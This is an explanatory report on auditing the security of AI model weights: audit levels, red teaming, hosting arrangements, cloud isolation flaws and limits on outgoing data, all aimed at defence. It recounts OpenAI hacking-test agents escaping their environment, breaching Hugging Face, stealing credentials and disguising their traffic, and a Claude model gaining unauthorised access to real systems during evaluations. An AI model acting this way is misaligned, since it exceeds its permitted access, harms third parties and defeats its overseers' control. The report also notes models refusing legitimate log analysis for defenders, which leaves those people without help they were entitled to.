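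At AAL-1, auditors test one system from the outside, read the documents the company provides and interview key staff about who is responsible for what. They can find obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documentation, but they accept most of the company's statements without checking them. In the example above, they would see the policy with 12 names but would probably never learn about the other 39 people.

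At AAL-2, auditors draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's own tests, examine samples of logs and decision records, and ask staff in several departments how things work in practice. These checks can reveal carelessness and basic failures of security controls, but they can miss problems in any system the auditors didn't sample. The auditors also assume the company isn't trying to deceive them. Most of the steps for checking who can read the weights would fit at this level.

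AAL-3 removes most of the limits on what auditors may look at. They monitor systems continuously and watch major decisions as the company makes them. The certification lapses automatically when something important changes. Auditors should detect most attempts at concealment, but could still be fooled by tampering with the monitoring system, collusion between several parties or compromised hardware.

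AAL-4 is meant to work even against a well-resourced company that is determined to cheat. Several audit teams work independently, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and try to defeat their own verification methods. They also offer rewards to whistleblowers who report a theft or undisclosed computing power. A completely new method of evasion could still succeed. Much of AAL-4 depends on secure hardware and cryptography that are not yet ready.

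The levels mostly address whether a company might be hiding something, but an honest company may not know that someone has stolen its model. A higher level would still help auditors detect a theft, because they would see more of the logs. However, skilled intruders may tamper with monitoring systems to hide their activity, which can defeat even an AAL-3 audit. An AAL-3 finding that no theft occurred therefore deserves less confidence than one about the company's own conduct.

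Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Since they published, outsiders have carried out several narrower reviews. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR examined one part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has published METR's review of a security incident and that Anthropic was planning a similar review. In October 2026 METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. These reviews show that companies will let outsiders examine sensitive matters and publish unfavourable findings. But each covered a single report, incident or system, so they don't amount to the broader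 audit that AAL-2 calls for, although the forecast date for AAL-2 has passed.

### What an audit of the main product can miss

A leading AI company has many models besides the one it advertises. Brundage and colleagues list checkpoints, research models, previews for partners, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, and custom weights moved to a customer's data centre. One of these may be much easier to steal than the main product, so an audit that correctly finds the main product well protected can still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness".

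An audit's limited scope is a particular concern for customers with their own fine-tuned models, because a different team may keep those models in ordinary storage that the auditor never examined.

A similar mistake is to test only the service that the public uses. A company may check logins carefully, limit how many questions each user can ask and watch for abuse, but leave other ways in, such as its weight storage or the systems that track its experiments, comparatively exposed. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had intellectual property related to AI research stolen.

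Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes its human feedback platforms, where outside workers converse with the company's models and rate their answers. The previous risk report, in February, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". About 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). For eleven months, until April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the filters that block help with biological weapons. It also switched off the logging of flagged conversations, so nobody reading those logs would have noticed.

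The company later used one of its models to search the raw transcripts. The model flagged 62 conversations as high-risk, not counting those from the company's own teams and from deliberate tests. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also concluded that the discovery made it more likely that there were other, similar problems it didn't know about. An auditor could reasonably infer the same, and should trust the rest of a company's inventory less if it turns out to have omitted one large system.

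An audit's findings therefore depend heavily on which systems the auditor examines. Suppose a company has 200 systems that hold weights, and five of them are badly protected. If the auditor examines the 20 most important systems, those 20 may well include none of the five, because companies tend to protect important systems better. Choosing 20 at random would catch at least one of the five about 41% of the time. An auditor who can examine only 20 might divide them between important systems and randomly chosen ones, and should state in the report how many systems were left out.

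Even if auditors test the right system, the company might later turn on a new tool or relax a filter. Auditors who tested a separate trial version may never have seen the settings that customers use. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend continuous automated checks for fast-changing settings and less frequent, deeper reviews of areas such as management and security culture.

### Penetration tests, red teams and joint exercises

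Testing a single rule is useful, but attackers can combine several small weaknesses. Companies hire security specialists to look for these combinations in three main ways.

In a penetration test, specialists look for weaknesses in an agreed set of systems and list the flaws to fix. The staff who defend those systems usually know about the test. A red team instead imitates a particular attacker with a goal, such as copying a decoy weight file out of the company's network. It chooses its own route and may work without telling the defenders, so the exercise also tests whether they notice and respond.

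In a joint exercise, often called purple-teaming, attackers and defenders work together. The attackers might copy out a decoy file in small pieces and then ask the defenders what they saw. If the defenders saw nothing, the two groups can adjust the alarm and try again the same afternoon. *AI Security Priorities* argues that this produces richer findings than keeping the groups apart, because the defenders learn from each technique immediately. But a joint exercise can't show how well the defenders would perform without warning, so a company that has done only joint exercises should also commission a red team.

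Red teams are much smaller than the attackers at the top of RAND's scale. Five people working for six weeks put in about 0.6 person-years. The state operation that defines SL4 involves 100 people for a year, about 170 times as much, and the one that defines SL5 involves 1,000 people for several years. If the small team fails to reach the weights, that is some evidence that ordinary criminals would fail too, but only weak evidence that a government would.

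Companies can narrow the gap by giving the red team a head start. For tests of defences against the most capable states, *AI Security Priorities* proposes giving testers an insider's login details, physical access to buildings, full knowledge of the systems, and the network access they would gain by exploiting an unknown software flaw. The team can then spend its six weeks on what happens after a break-in. The exercise doesn't show how likely a break-in is, but a company that fears a powerful state should probably assume one will eventually happen.

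Even with these advantages, *AI Security Priorities* concludes that no commercial service can fully simulate attacks by the best-resourced states. Companies can generally buy red-teaming that imitates criminal groups and some leading state institutions, although it is often expensive. Top state attackers have resources that a private company cannot legally or practically assemble, such as recruited spies and access built up over decades. The paper suggests that government red teams using real intelligence could do better, and that near-continuous testing may be more useful than occasional exercises. It cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at each operating reactor site.

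The terms of an exercise affect how much its result is worth. A company can hire too few testers, forbid the most effective attacks and still report that a red team failed to steal its model. To prevent this, *AI Security Priorities* calls for written specifications that set out:

- the testers' expertise, person-years of effort and operating budget
- which tactics they may use, including malicious software, deception of staff and physical entry
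- whether the security team knows about the exercise
- how the company should handle weaknesses that testers found but couldn't exploit

The specifications should also cover targets that a conventional team might overlook, such as training systems, checkpoints, the machines that run models for users, and internal AI tools that could help an intruder work faster. No widely accepted standard of this kind exists yet. Until one does, readers of a red-team report should check which tactics were forbidden before they read its conclusion. If testers were not allowed to send deceptive emails to staff, their failure to break in is little evidence that the company could stop an attacker who would start that way.

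Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to AI developers, and two of the three are co-founders with a financial stake in it. The paper discloses this and acknowledges that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. RAND, where several other authors work, had independent reviewers check specifically for bias. The conflict is a reason to be cautious about the paper's estimate of how much testing companies need. It gives less reason to doubt that commercial teams fall short of top state attackers. A firm that sells red-teaming would gain little by exaggerating its product's limits, although it might gain from demand for more ambitious exercises.

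### Whether better audit results mean fewer thefts

An audit can find real weaknesses without reducing the number of successful attacks. The company might fix minor problems while a serious one remains, or a good result might make managers complacent. Nobody appears to have shown yet that companies that do well in AI security assessments go on to have fewer incidents, and *AI Security Priorities* calls for studies of whether they do.

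It would be difficult to show directly that companies with better audit results suffer fewer thefts, because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose that companies with poor results have a 10% chance of a theft each year and those with good results have a 5% chance. A study would need about 435 company-years of data from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With ten companies in each group, that would take more than 43 years.

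Even this assumes that someone discovers every theft. Companies with better security may discover more of them, which would make good audits appear to be linked to more thefts. A study that counted only publicly reported thefts would also be biased, because some companies disclose more than others.

Researchers could get useful evidence sooner by testing the audits themselves. They could have two teams examine the same company separately and compare their findings. They could also plant weaknesses that the auditors don't know about, such as an extra account that can read a decoy file, and count how many the auditors find. If the auditors found 12 out of 20, the audit's detection rate would be roughly 60%. This estimate would apply only to weaknesses like the planted ones, and a skilled attacker might use a quite different kind.

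### The auditor as a security risk

Every outside auditor is another person who might steal information, lose a laptop or fall for a phishing email. A security auditor doesn't usually need to see the weights, because decoy files and access settings are enough for most tests. But the audit itself produces sensitive material, such as a report listing every copy of a model and every unfixed weakness, which would be very helpful to a thief.

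The most detailed proposals on outside access concern people who evaluate models, but many also apply to security auditors. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes three levels of access, labelled AL1 to AL3. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send questions to a model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings or permission to fine-tune it, and white-box access includes the weights, training data and full documentation. These levels are unrelated to the AI Assurance Levels, which have a similar abbreviation.

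Researchers working with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security research institute, drew on discussions with 39 experts in a project supported by Google. Their matrix rates each combination of access type and risk type as low, medium or high. The risk of model theft is high when an evaluator can read the model's internals. It is still medium when the evaluator can only ask questions, because someone could use many answers to train an imitation. Permission to change the weights carries the greatest overall risk. The researchers describe the ratings as indicative, and base them on published research, reported incidents and expert opinion rather than measured frequencies.

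Hurel and colleagues recommend assessing an evaluator's own security before granting access, giving evaluators only the access that the task requires, recording their sessions, and using systems from which they cannot export data. They also recommend that accounts expire automatically and that contracts require the evaluator to destroy data afterwards and report any breach. Contracts and approvals aren't enough if recipients can download a model, because closing their accounts doesn't remove the copies they already have. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

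On-site review avoids some of these problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest it, along with monitored devices issued by the company. However, auditors who work entirely on the company's machines may reveal what they are about to test. The company could then fix a problem just before they look and undo the fix when they leave. The test environment should therefore also prevent the company from watching or influencing the tests.

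A company can also use security as an excuse to keep auditors away from embarrassing evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an independent mediator resolve disputes quickly, and that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. In the earlier example, an auditor who couldn't see the membership of the "infrastructure" group should report that the company had not shown who could read the weights.

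An outside tester's computers can create security problems even if everyone involved is honest. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a Claude model reached the internet from or through another organisation's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic attributed this to a mistake in the environment's setup. It now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to disconnect the test environment from the internet by default, check the settings before each evaluation and monitor the model in real time. Anthropic also acknowledged that its wider effort to strengthen security in the spring had missed evaluations, particularly those run by third parties.

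### Access to Mythos Preview through a contractor

In April 2026 a small group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released to only about 40 organisations because of its ability to find security flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account. The group met in a private online chat and got in on the day Anthropic announced the model. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company.

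SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, and that the contractor did evaluation work. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems.

The company's August risk report seems to describe the same incident, although The Next Web's account doesn't connect the two. According to the report, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview. Nobody took the weights, reached customers' data or breached Anthropic's core networks.

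The group used the model as Anthropic delivers it, by sending it questions, and never had a copy. The incident was therefore a compromise, not a leak as some headlines called it. Anthropic could end it by closing the route the group had used, which would not have worked if someone had taken the weights. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, argued that if a random online group had got in, China must have done so already. This is a guess, and the article gives no evidence of Chinese access.

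Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but only learned about it from an outside tip. An auditor would want to know why the company's own monitoring hadn't detected the access during the previous two weeks. Tests of a company's response should therefore measure the time to containment from the start of an intrusion as well as from the first alarm. The auditor should also use a contractor's account to test the routes that contractors use, since a login issued for legitimate work may give access to more than anyone intended.

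### Independence, payment and in-house audit

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. An audit firm that depends on one developer for much of its income has a reason to avoid upsetting it, and a developer can look for a more lenient firm next time. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial relationships, using standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and requiring a waiting period before people move between audit firms and the companies they audit. At AAL-2, they also want auditors to have several sources of income. At AAL-3, the money must come from somewhere other than the audited company. For example, all large developers could pay into a fund that an independent body uses to hire and assign auditors.

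Selling advice creates a different conflict, because a firm that designed a company's access controls would be judging its own work if it later audited them. US law restricts the consulting services that financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit. *AI Security Priorities* suggests a similar separation for AI security, along with regular changes of auditor and outside reviews of audit quality. But few people understand both advanced AI systems and the methods of skilled attackers, so a developer might struggle to find a competent auditor if every firm that had advised it were ineligible. The rule could start more narrowly, by barring auditors from reviewing controls that their own firm designed or repaired.

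Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises accounting firms in the United States. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so an auditor would be taking a risk by approving a company too easily, provided that the body re-examined some of the auditor's work.

An in-house audit team already knows the company's systems, can test them all year, and doesn't require the company to give sensitive information to another organisation. But its members depend on the company's managers for their budget and careers, and they may share their colleagues' assumptions about which systems matter.

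In an unusual internal review reported by The Next Web, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether part of the draft August risk report misrepresented or omitted anything. The review took 24 minutes. The model judged the section largely faithful, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to the complete removal of an incident it considered important. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but said it would have needed more time to fully address some of them. An internal reviewer can therefore find real problems without having the power to make the company correct them before publication. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but had not done so as of August.

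In-house and outside audits work best together. The internal team can run hundreds of checks a year, and an outside auditor can repeat a random selection to see whether they give the same results. The outside auditor should also add checks the internal team didn't think of, and should report to both the board and the managers responsible for security.

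## Models that customers entrust to a host

A company that puts its model on someone else's machines needs a contractual right to do most of the checks in a security audit itself. Without that right, the checks it can do depend on what it handed over and whether it kept a copy.

### Three hosting arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a business trains a model itself, keeps the original, and uploads a copy to a host, which runs it. The host usually encrypts the stored copy but has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Some hosts let the customer control the encryption key, so the customer can cut off access later. The host can still read the weights while the model is running, unless it uses special hardware that prevents this.

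In another arrangement, a business pays a provider to fine-tune the provider's own model on the business's data. The result is often an adapter that the business never holds. *ModeLeak*, a 2024 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives an example from Vertex AI, Google's service for training and running models. The export button for a tuned language model was greyed out, and the adapter was in storage that Google managed. A customer in this position has no file to compare with the host's. It can save the model's answers to a set of questions on the day it accepts the model, then ask the same questions later. Different answers might reveal a swapped model, but this check can't detect copying of the adapter.

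Many frontier developers are customers too, because they rent data centres from cloud companies. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, give OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google as examples. The developer runs its own software on the rented machines and decides which of its staff can read the weights. The cloud company controls the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides machines between customers. An administrator with enough control over that software could probably read the weights from memory.

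| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | Who holds the keys | Who holds the logs | What the customer can check alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A business uploads its own model | Its own staff, the host's automated accounts and some of the host's administrators | Usually the host, though some customers control their own key | The host, which may share some of them | The hash of the original, and whether the hosted model gives the same answers |
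| A business has a provider's model fine-tuned | The host's automated accounts and some administrators, but often not the customer | The host | The host | Whether the answers have changed |
| A frontier developer rents machines | The developer's staff, and possibly the cloud company's administrators | Usually the developer, often through the cloud company's key service | The developer for its own software, the cloud company for the hardware and its own staff | Its own files, settings and logs, but not the layer underneath |

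A frontier developer that spends billions of dollars with a cloud company can demand inspections and custom security terms. A law firm with one adapter will usually have to accept the host's standard contract, even though it is the least able to check the host's security for itself.

### From upload to deletion

A hosted model passes through several systems, and someone could copy or change it in any of them.

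A customer may upload a model to the wrong place. Prompt Risk DB, a collection of AI security cases, describes a researcher who registered an organisation account on Hugging Face under a company's name. Employees mistook it for the company's own account, joined it and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and change. To test this step, an auditor uploads a decoy model the way staff normally would, then checks who owns the account and the storage where it arrived.

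Once the file is in storage, the main risk is that too many people and programs can open it. The auditor exports the permissions and tries to open the decoy from a second customer's account. Write permission matters as much as read permission, since anyone who can overwrite the file can replace the model.

To run the model, the host copies the file onto a machine with AI chips. It may first convert the weights to another format or merge an adapter into its base model, which creates another copy to protect. Some file formats can carry code that runs as soon as a machine opens the file, so someone who alters a model could use it to attack other systems that the machine can reach. The auditor can alter a decoy model in storage and check whether the loading system rejects it.

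While the model runs, its weights are normally unencrypted in memory, and other customers' programs may be running on the same hardware. The auditor can rent space as another customer and try to reach the decoy. A customer that kept the original model can compare its answers with the hosted model's to check whether the host is running a different version.

Backups are easy to overlook because hardly anyone opens them. The backup system may have its own administrators and an automated account that can read everything. Restoring an old backup over the current file also changes the model, even if someone does it by accident. The auditor can ask an employee who has access only to the backups to restore the decoy to a new location, then check whether this sets off an alarm.

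When a customer deletes a model, the host may remove it from the customer's screen immediately but keep copies in backups, temporary storage and merged versions. To check for this, the auditor deletes a decoy model, waits for the host's stated deadline to pass, and then looks for copies in each of those places.

### The Vertex AI upload flaw

In March 2026 Unit 42 told Google about a flaw in the Vertex AI software kit, which customers run on their own computers to upload and manage models. The flaw could have sent a customer's model to a stranger. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle*, published in June after Google had fixed the problem, explains the flaw.

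If a customer didn't say where to store an uploaded model, the kit chose a storage location whose name could be predicted by anyone who knew the customer's project ID. If storage with that name already existed, the kit used it without checking who owned it. An outsider could therefore create the storage first and wait for the model to arrive. In Unit 42's test, the researchers' program replaced the uploaded file with a different one before Google's automated account fetched it, about two and a half seconds after the upload.

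The model leaked as soon as it reached the outsider's storage, whether or not the outsider then replaced it. When Google's service opened the replacement file, code inside it obtained credentials for an automated account in the Google-managed project where the model ran. With those credentials, the researchers could read files from other deployments in the same project, including a complete model with its trained weights, and list the names of the customer's data tables.

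All of this took place in a test environment, and Unit 42 reports no real victims. The test doesn't show that an outsider could have gone on to read unrelated customers' models. The attack worked only if the customer hadn't specified a storage location and their default storage didn't yet exist in that region. But a new customer following the normal instructions could meet both conditions, and Google gave the flaw its top severity rating. Google added a random element to the storage name on 31 March and a check of who owned the storage on 15 April.

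Many standard audit checks would have missed the flaw. Reviewing the customer's access settings would have revealed nothing wrong, because the model went to storage outside the customer's control. A general security certificate for Google's data centres might well not have covered a program that runs on customers' computers. A decoy uploaded as a test would have gone to the right place unless an outsider had already claimed the name.

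An auditor could have caught the flaw with two accounts, one acting as the customer and the other as the outsider. From the outsider's account, the auditor would create storage under the name the kit was about to choose, then check whether the kit refused to use it. The auditor would first have to read the kit's code to learn how it chose names. Unit 42 used a large language model to search the code for places where a customer's details determined which cloud resource the kit used. It says such analysis once took days but is now much faster. Auditors could examine other hosts' upload tools in the same way.

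An auditor who knew nothing about the flaw could still have detected an actual diversion by checking the logs. If the customer has switched on the relevant log, it should record any upload to the customer's own storage. By comparing that log with the list of registered models, the auditor would have found a model with no record of its upload.

Comparing hashes would have caught the replacement of the model, but not copying. The customer would have had to compute a hash before the upload, and someone would have had to compare it with the hash of the file that the host was about to load. If the host had computed the first hash after fetching the file, it would have recorded the replacement as genuine. If the outsider had only copied the model, the hashes would have matched because the original would not have changed.

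Customers can still check whether the flaw affected them. Unit 42 names versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the kit as vulnerable, but these were just the latest versions when it ran its tests, and the second fix came only in 1.148.0. A cautious auditor would list all uploads made with a version before 1.148.0 and confirm that each went to storage the customer owned.

### Isolation failures in 2024

Researchers had already found serious weaknesses at several hosts in 2024. One reason is that a training job or model file can contain a program the customer chose, so a host must routinely run strangers' code. The security company Wiz argued that this makes AI services especially prone to failures of tenant isolation. Wiz's *SAPwned* was the third report in a series, after research on Hugging Face and Replicate, another company that runs models for customers.

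SAP AI Core is a service from the business software company SAP for training and running models. Wiz's researchers signed up as ordinary customers and started a training job. From inside the job, they got around the network restrictions and found several internal systems that required no password. They could list files of code and training data from many customers, and they gained full control of the cluster, the group of machines that ran customers' jobs. An attacker with that control could have stolen or altered other customers' models. Wiz says that no customer data was compromised. SAP issued its first fix in February 2024, and Wiz got past it 12 days later. SAP had fixed all the reported flaws by mid-May.

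Unit 42's two findings about Vertex AI that year concerned automated accounts with too much access. Training jobs ran under an account that could by default read, change and delete all the storage in a customer's project. Separately, if a customer deployed a malicious model from a public library, that model could copy all the other models in the project, including adapters that the customer couldn't export.

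Google fixed both problems. But two years later, the malicious file in Unit 42's upload test obtained credentials for an automated account with the same name, and that account could again read other deployments' models. An auditor should therefore test what such accounts can read now, even if the host has fixed every flaw researchers reported.

Dataconomy (2024) reports that in 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to Spaces, where users share AI apps, and suspected that someone had read some of the passwords and keys stored there. The company revoked keys and notified the affected users. Someone with a valid key may be able to download a private model even if the host's isolation works. After a theft of keys, an auditor would therefore also want to know which files had been opened with each key before the host revoked it.

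### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

AI agents belonging to OpenAI carried out the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on a set of problems when they got out of the test environment and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers.

According to OpenAI's August report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users and gained administrator-level access to a cluster. They took credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read parts of private datasets and posted some of the data on public pages. One agent downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account.

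Hugging Face's first notice, on 16 July, left open whether the intruder had reached customers' data. The company gave a fuller account on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models. The only customer records the agents read concerned searches of datasets.

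Anyone who downloaded a public model before July can check part of this account by comparing that file with the current one. Copying a public model does no harm, because anyone may have it. The owner of a private model can look for tampering in the same way if they kept the original, but has to rely on Hugging Face's investigation to find out whether an intruder read the model.

That investigation recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, from 9 to 13 July. Many of the details came from logs the agents left on another company's machine, which they had used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs while stopping the intrusion and matched them with its own. A more careful intruder might not have left such a record, and Hugging Face would have had to rely on its own logs.

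Hugging Face used AI to analyse the logs in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, which *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. These models refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

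The agents had disguised much of their traffic. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the security firm noze, a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets, such as passwords and keys. Hugging Face found the rest by decoding the traffic. If it had stopped after the simple search, it might have told some customers that their credentials were safe when they weren't.

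The summary also reports that network records ruled out bulk extraction of data. This is more reassuring for the owner of a very large model than for the owner of an adapter, because an adapter could be smaller than the 731-megabyte file that an agent did download.

Hugging Face decoded most of the disguised traffic and could count only the actions it had recovered. As of the end of July, no independent forensic team had publicly confirmed its findings about customers' content. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published by outside researchers in September, was based on more than 80,000 pieces of the agents' code and data that the researchers had reassembled from public web links. Some of these pieces contained Hugging Face keys. The company said it already had this material and had revoked the keys in July. But it had not known about these links,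 which had been public for more than two months.

This supports Hugging Face's account of what the agents took, but also shows that the company hadn't found every place the agents had put it. None of the published evidence suggests that the agents copied a customer's private model. That is more reassuring for owners of private models than the first notice was, but it doesn't prove that their models weren't copied.

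### Whether hosts should check their own customers and themselves

Heim and colleagues want companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to take more responsibility for AI security. These companies would protect AI systems from theft, record how customers use their machines, and verify certain facts about customers' work. In some cases, they would cut off customers who break the rules.

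There is a strong case for having hosts protect customers' models. A customer can't lock the data centre or repair the software that separates its files from other customers' files. A host can protect thousands of customers with one improvement, and its records could help investigators identify who was responsible for an incident. Heim and colleagues argue that hosts could do much of this with information they already have. Billing data and basic hardware measurements can probably show whether a customer is training a large model or just running one, and how much computing power it has used.

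A host would need access to a customer's code and data to verify details such as which data the customer trained on. That access would give the host's staff, and anyone who broke into the host's systems, another way to steal the model. Heim and colleagues therefore prefer methods that don't use confidential information, and suggest that secure hardware might eventually let customers prove more without revealing anything sensitive.

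A host has a conflict of interest when it checks its own security. If it discovers a leak, it may have to pay compensation and will probably lose customers, so it has a reason not to search hard. It may also compete with its customers or own part of a rival. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that cloud companies and AI developers have close ties, which competition authorities in the United States and Britain were examining in 2024. They want the rules to apply even when the host and developer belong to the same company, which would stop companies from avoiding oversight by calling the work internal but would still leave the host reporting on itself.

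The proposal concerns the largest AI systems and excludes services that only offer access to ready-made models, so a small business with an adapter would gain little from it directly. The American record-keeping rules in the paper's main example came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Only the host can protect a customer's model and record who accesses it, so it should do both, but someone else should check the results. The host's conflict of interest is less serious if it sends each customer a copy of the access records as they are created, before it knows which entries will be embarrassing.

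### An audit programme for a host

A host with thousands of customers can't let each one send its own auditor. One shared audit can test the systems that all customers use, such as storage, backups and isolation, but each customer also needs evidence about its own model. The auditor can do nearly all of the shared audit with decoy models and accounts opened for the purpose.

Isolation tests should come first, because one failure may expose every customer. The auditor puts a decoy in one account and tries to list, read, change and delete it from another. The SAP case suggests testers should work from inside a training job or a running model as well as from the login page. They should also run some tests with the host's network restrictions lifted, because at SAP those restrictions were the main obstacle and several systems behind them had no protection of their own. The host should repeat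 the tests after every repair and in each region it configures separately.

For automated accounts, the auditor can work out the largest number of customers whose models can be read with a single credential. Consider a host with 3,000 customers spread evenly over six regions. A thief who steals one credential can reach one customer's models if each customer's models run under a separate account, or 500 customers' models if all the models in a region share an account. A credential for a central backup system might give access to all 3,000 customers' models. The auditor calculates this number from the exported permissions, then tests it by logging in with the credentials. According to noze, a single stolen credential gave administrator access to several clusters at Hugging Face because of a configuration error. An auditor using a check like this could have found the error before the agents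 did.

Customers that upload a model should compute its hash first and send the hash to the host by a separate route. The host's loading system should compare the file's hash with the customer's every time it loads the model, and refuse to run a file that doesn't match. A daily check could come after a malicious file had already run. If the host converts the file for its chips, the hash will change, so the host has to record the hash before and after each conversion. If the host trains an adapter and the customer never holds a copy, the customer should ask for a signed hash as soon as training ends. The auditor can then check later versions against that hash, though it can't show that the host trained the adapter properly.

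The host should give customers a record of every time a person or program opened their model, with the time, the account, the type of action and the network address. The address can help expose a thief with a stolen credential, who appears in the log under a legitimate name. The records should go to storage that the customer controls, where an intruder at the host can't edit them. To test this, the auditor has someone open a decoy model through the normal tools, the backup system and an emergency account, and checks that all three events appear in the customer's copy. The auditor should also ask how long the host keeps its own records. If it keeps them for 90 days and a model has been there for 14 months, the host has no record of who opened the model during roughly the first 11 months.

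Deletion is harder to check because a search can miss copies that the host has converted or merged. The auditor should search for the decoy's hash and for distinctive sequences of numbers from its weights, which may survive some conversions. Deletion is easier to check if the host uses a separate encryption key for each customer. Once the host destroys the key, every copy encrypted with it becomes unreadable, including those in old backups. The auditor can test this by trying to restore a copy from a backup. Destroying the key doesn't help with copies that were saved unencrypted or already stolen.

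The contract should require the host to notify a customer when an intruder reaches a system that holds its model, even if the host doesn't yet know whether the intruder opened the model file. Hugging Face published its first notice three days after the intrusion ended, and advised users to replace their access keys as a precaution. It gave a count of the affected datasets 11 days later. A contract that covered only confirmed access could have left customers waiting for that count before acting. The notice should state which logs the host searched, what period they cover and what is missing. The host should update it as the investigation continues.

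The auditor can test all this with a drill. The auditor tells the host that someone has stolen a particular decoy credential, and asks which customers' models it could give access to and which it was used to access. If the host needs three weeks to answer, customers should expect to wait at least that long after a real theft, when the intruder may have deleted some of the logs.

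## Checking outgoing traffic for stolen weights

An intruder who can read a model's weights still has to get them out of the data centre. Someone inside the building could carry out a disk, but a remote intruder has to send the weights over the network, and a frontier model takes up terabytes. A company can limit how much data leaves its servers and check for weights hidden in the data that does leave.

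### Limits on outgoing data

Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed capping the total data sent out by the servers that answer customers, much as the SL5 standard caps what can leave an enclave. A cap is fairly simple to enforce because the device that enforces it only has to count bytes, not recognise an attack. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, explain that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over its network, whatever method they used. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it limits outgoing data in this way.

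A company can set very low caps on remote logins, error logs and similar traffic. Replies to customers are harder to restrict, because sending them is the purpose of the service. In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that is about 600 GB, roughly the size of a large model. Greenblatt's proposal assumes that a company's outgoing data is similar in size to the weights of its most capable model. If a company sent out 100 times the size of the weights every day, an intruder could fit the whole model into 1% of one day's traffic without exceeding the cap.

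### How long a theft would take

The number of days an intruder needs is

model size ÷ (outgoing data per day × share of it usable for hidden data).

An intruder stealing 1 TB of weights from servers that send out 1,000 GB a day would need one day if they could use all of that traffic. If only 0.5% of the traffic could carry hidden data, the intruder could send 5 GB a day and would need 200 days. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut that to 50 days.

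| What the intruder sends | All traffic usable | 0.5% of traffic usable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB of weights | 1 day | 200 days |
| The same weights, compressed fourfold | 6 hours | 50 days |
| A 100 MB adapter | About 9 seconds | About 29 minutes |

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that weights can be compressed far more than standard practice suggests, so a thief may have to send much less data than the size of the stored file. An auditor should therefore ask what compression the company assumed when it set its cap on outgoing traffic, and recalculate how long a theft would take with stronger compression.

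A thief who hides the weights in replies to customers also has to receive those replies, so only the ones sent to accounts the thief controls are useful. If those accounts receive 1% of the traffic in the example, and the thief can use 0.5% of that, the thief gets 50 MB a day. At that rate, stealing the full model would take about 55 years, but stealing the adapter would take only two days. Limiting how much each account can receive and checking who opens accounts therefore make stealing the full model take much longer.

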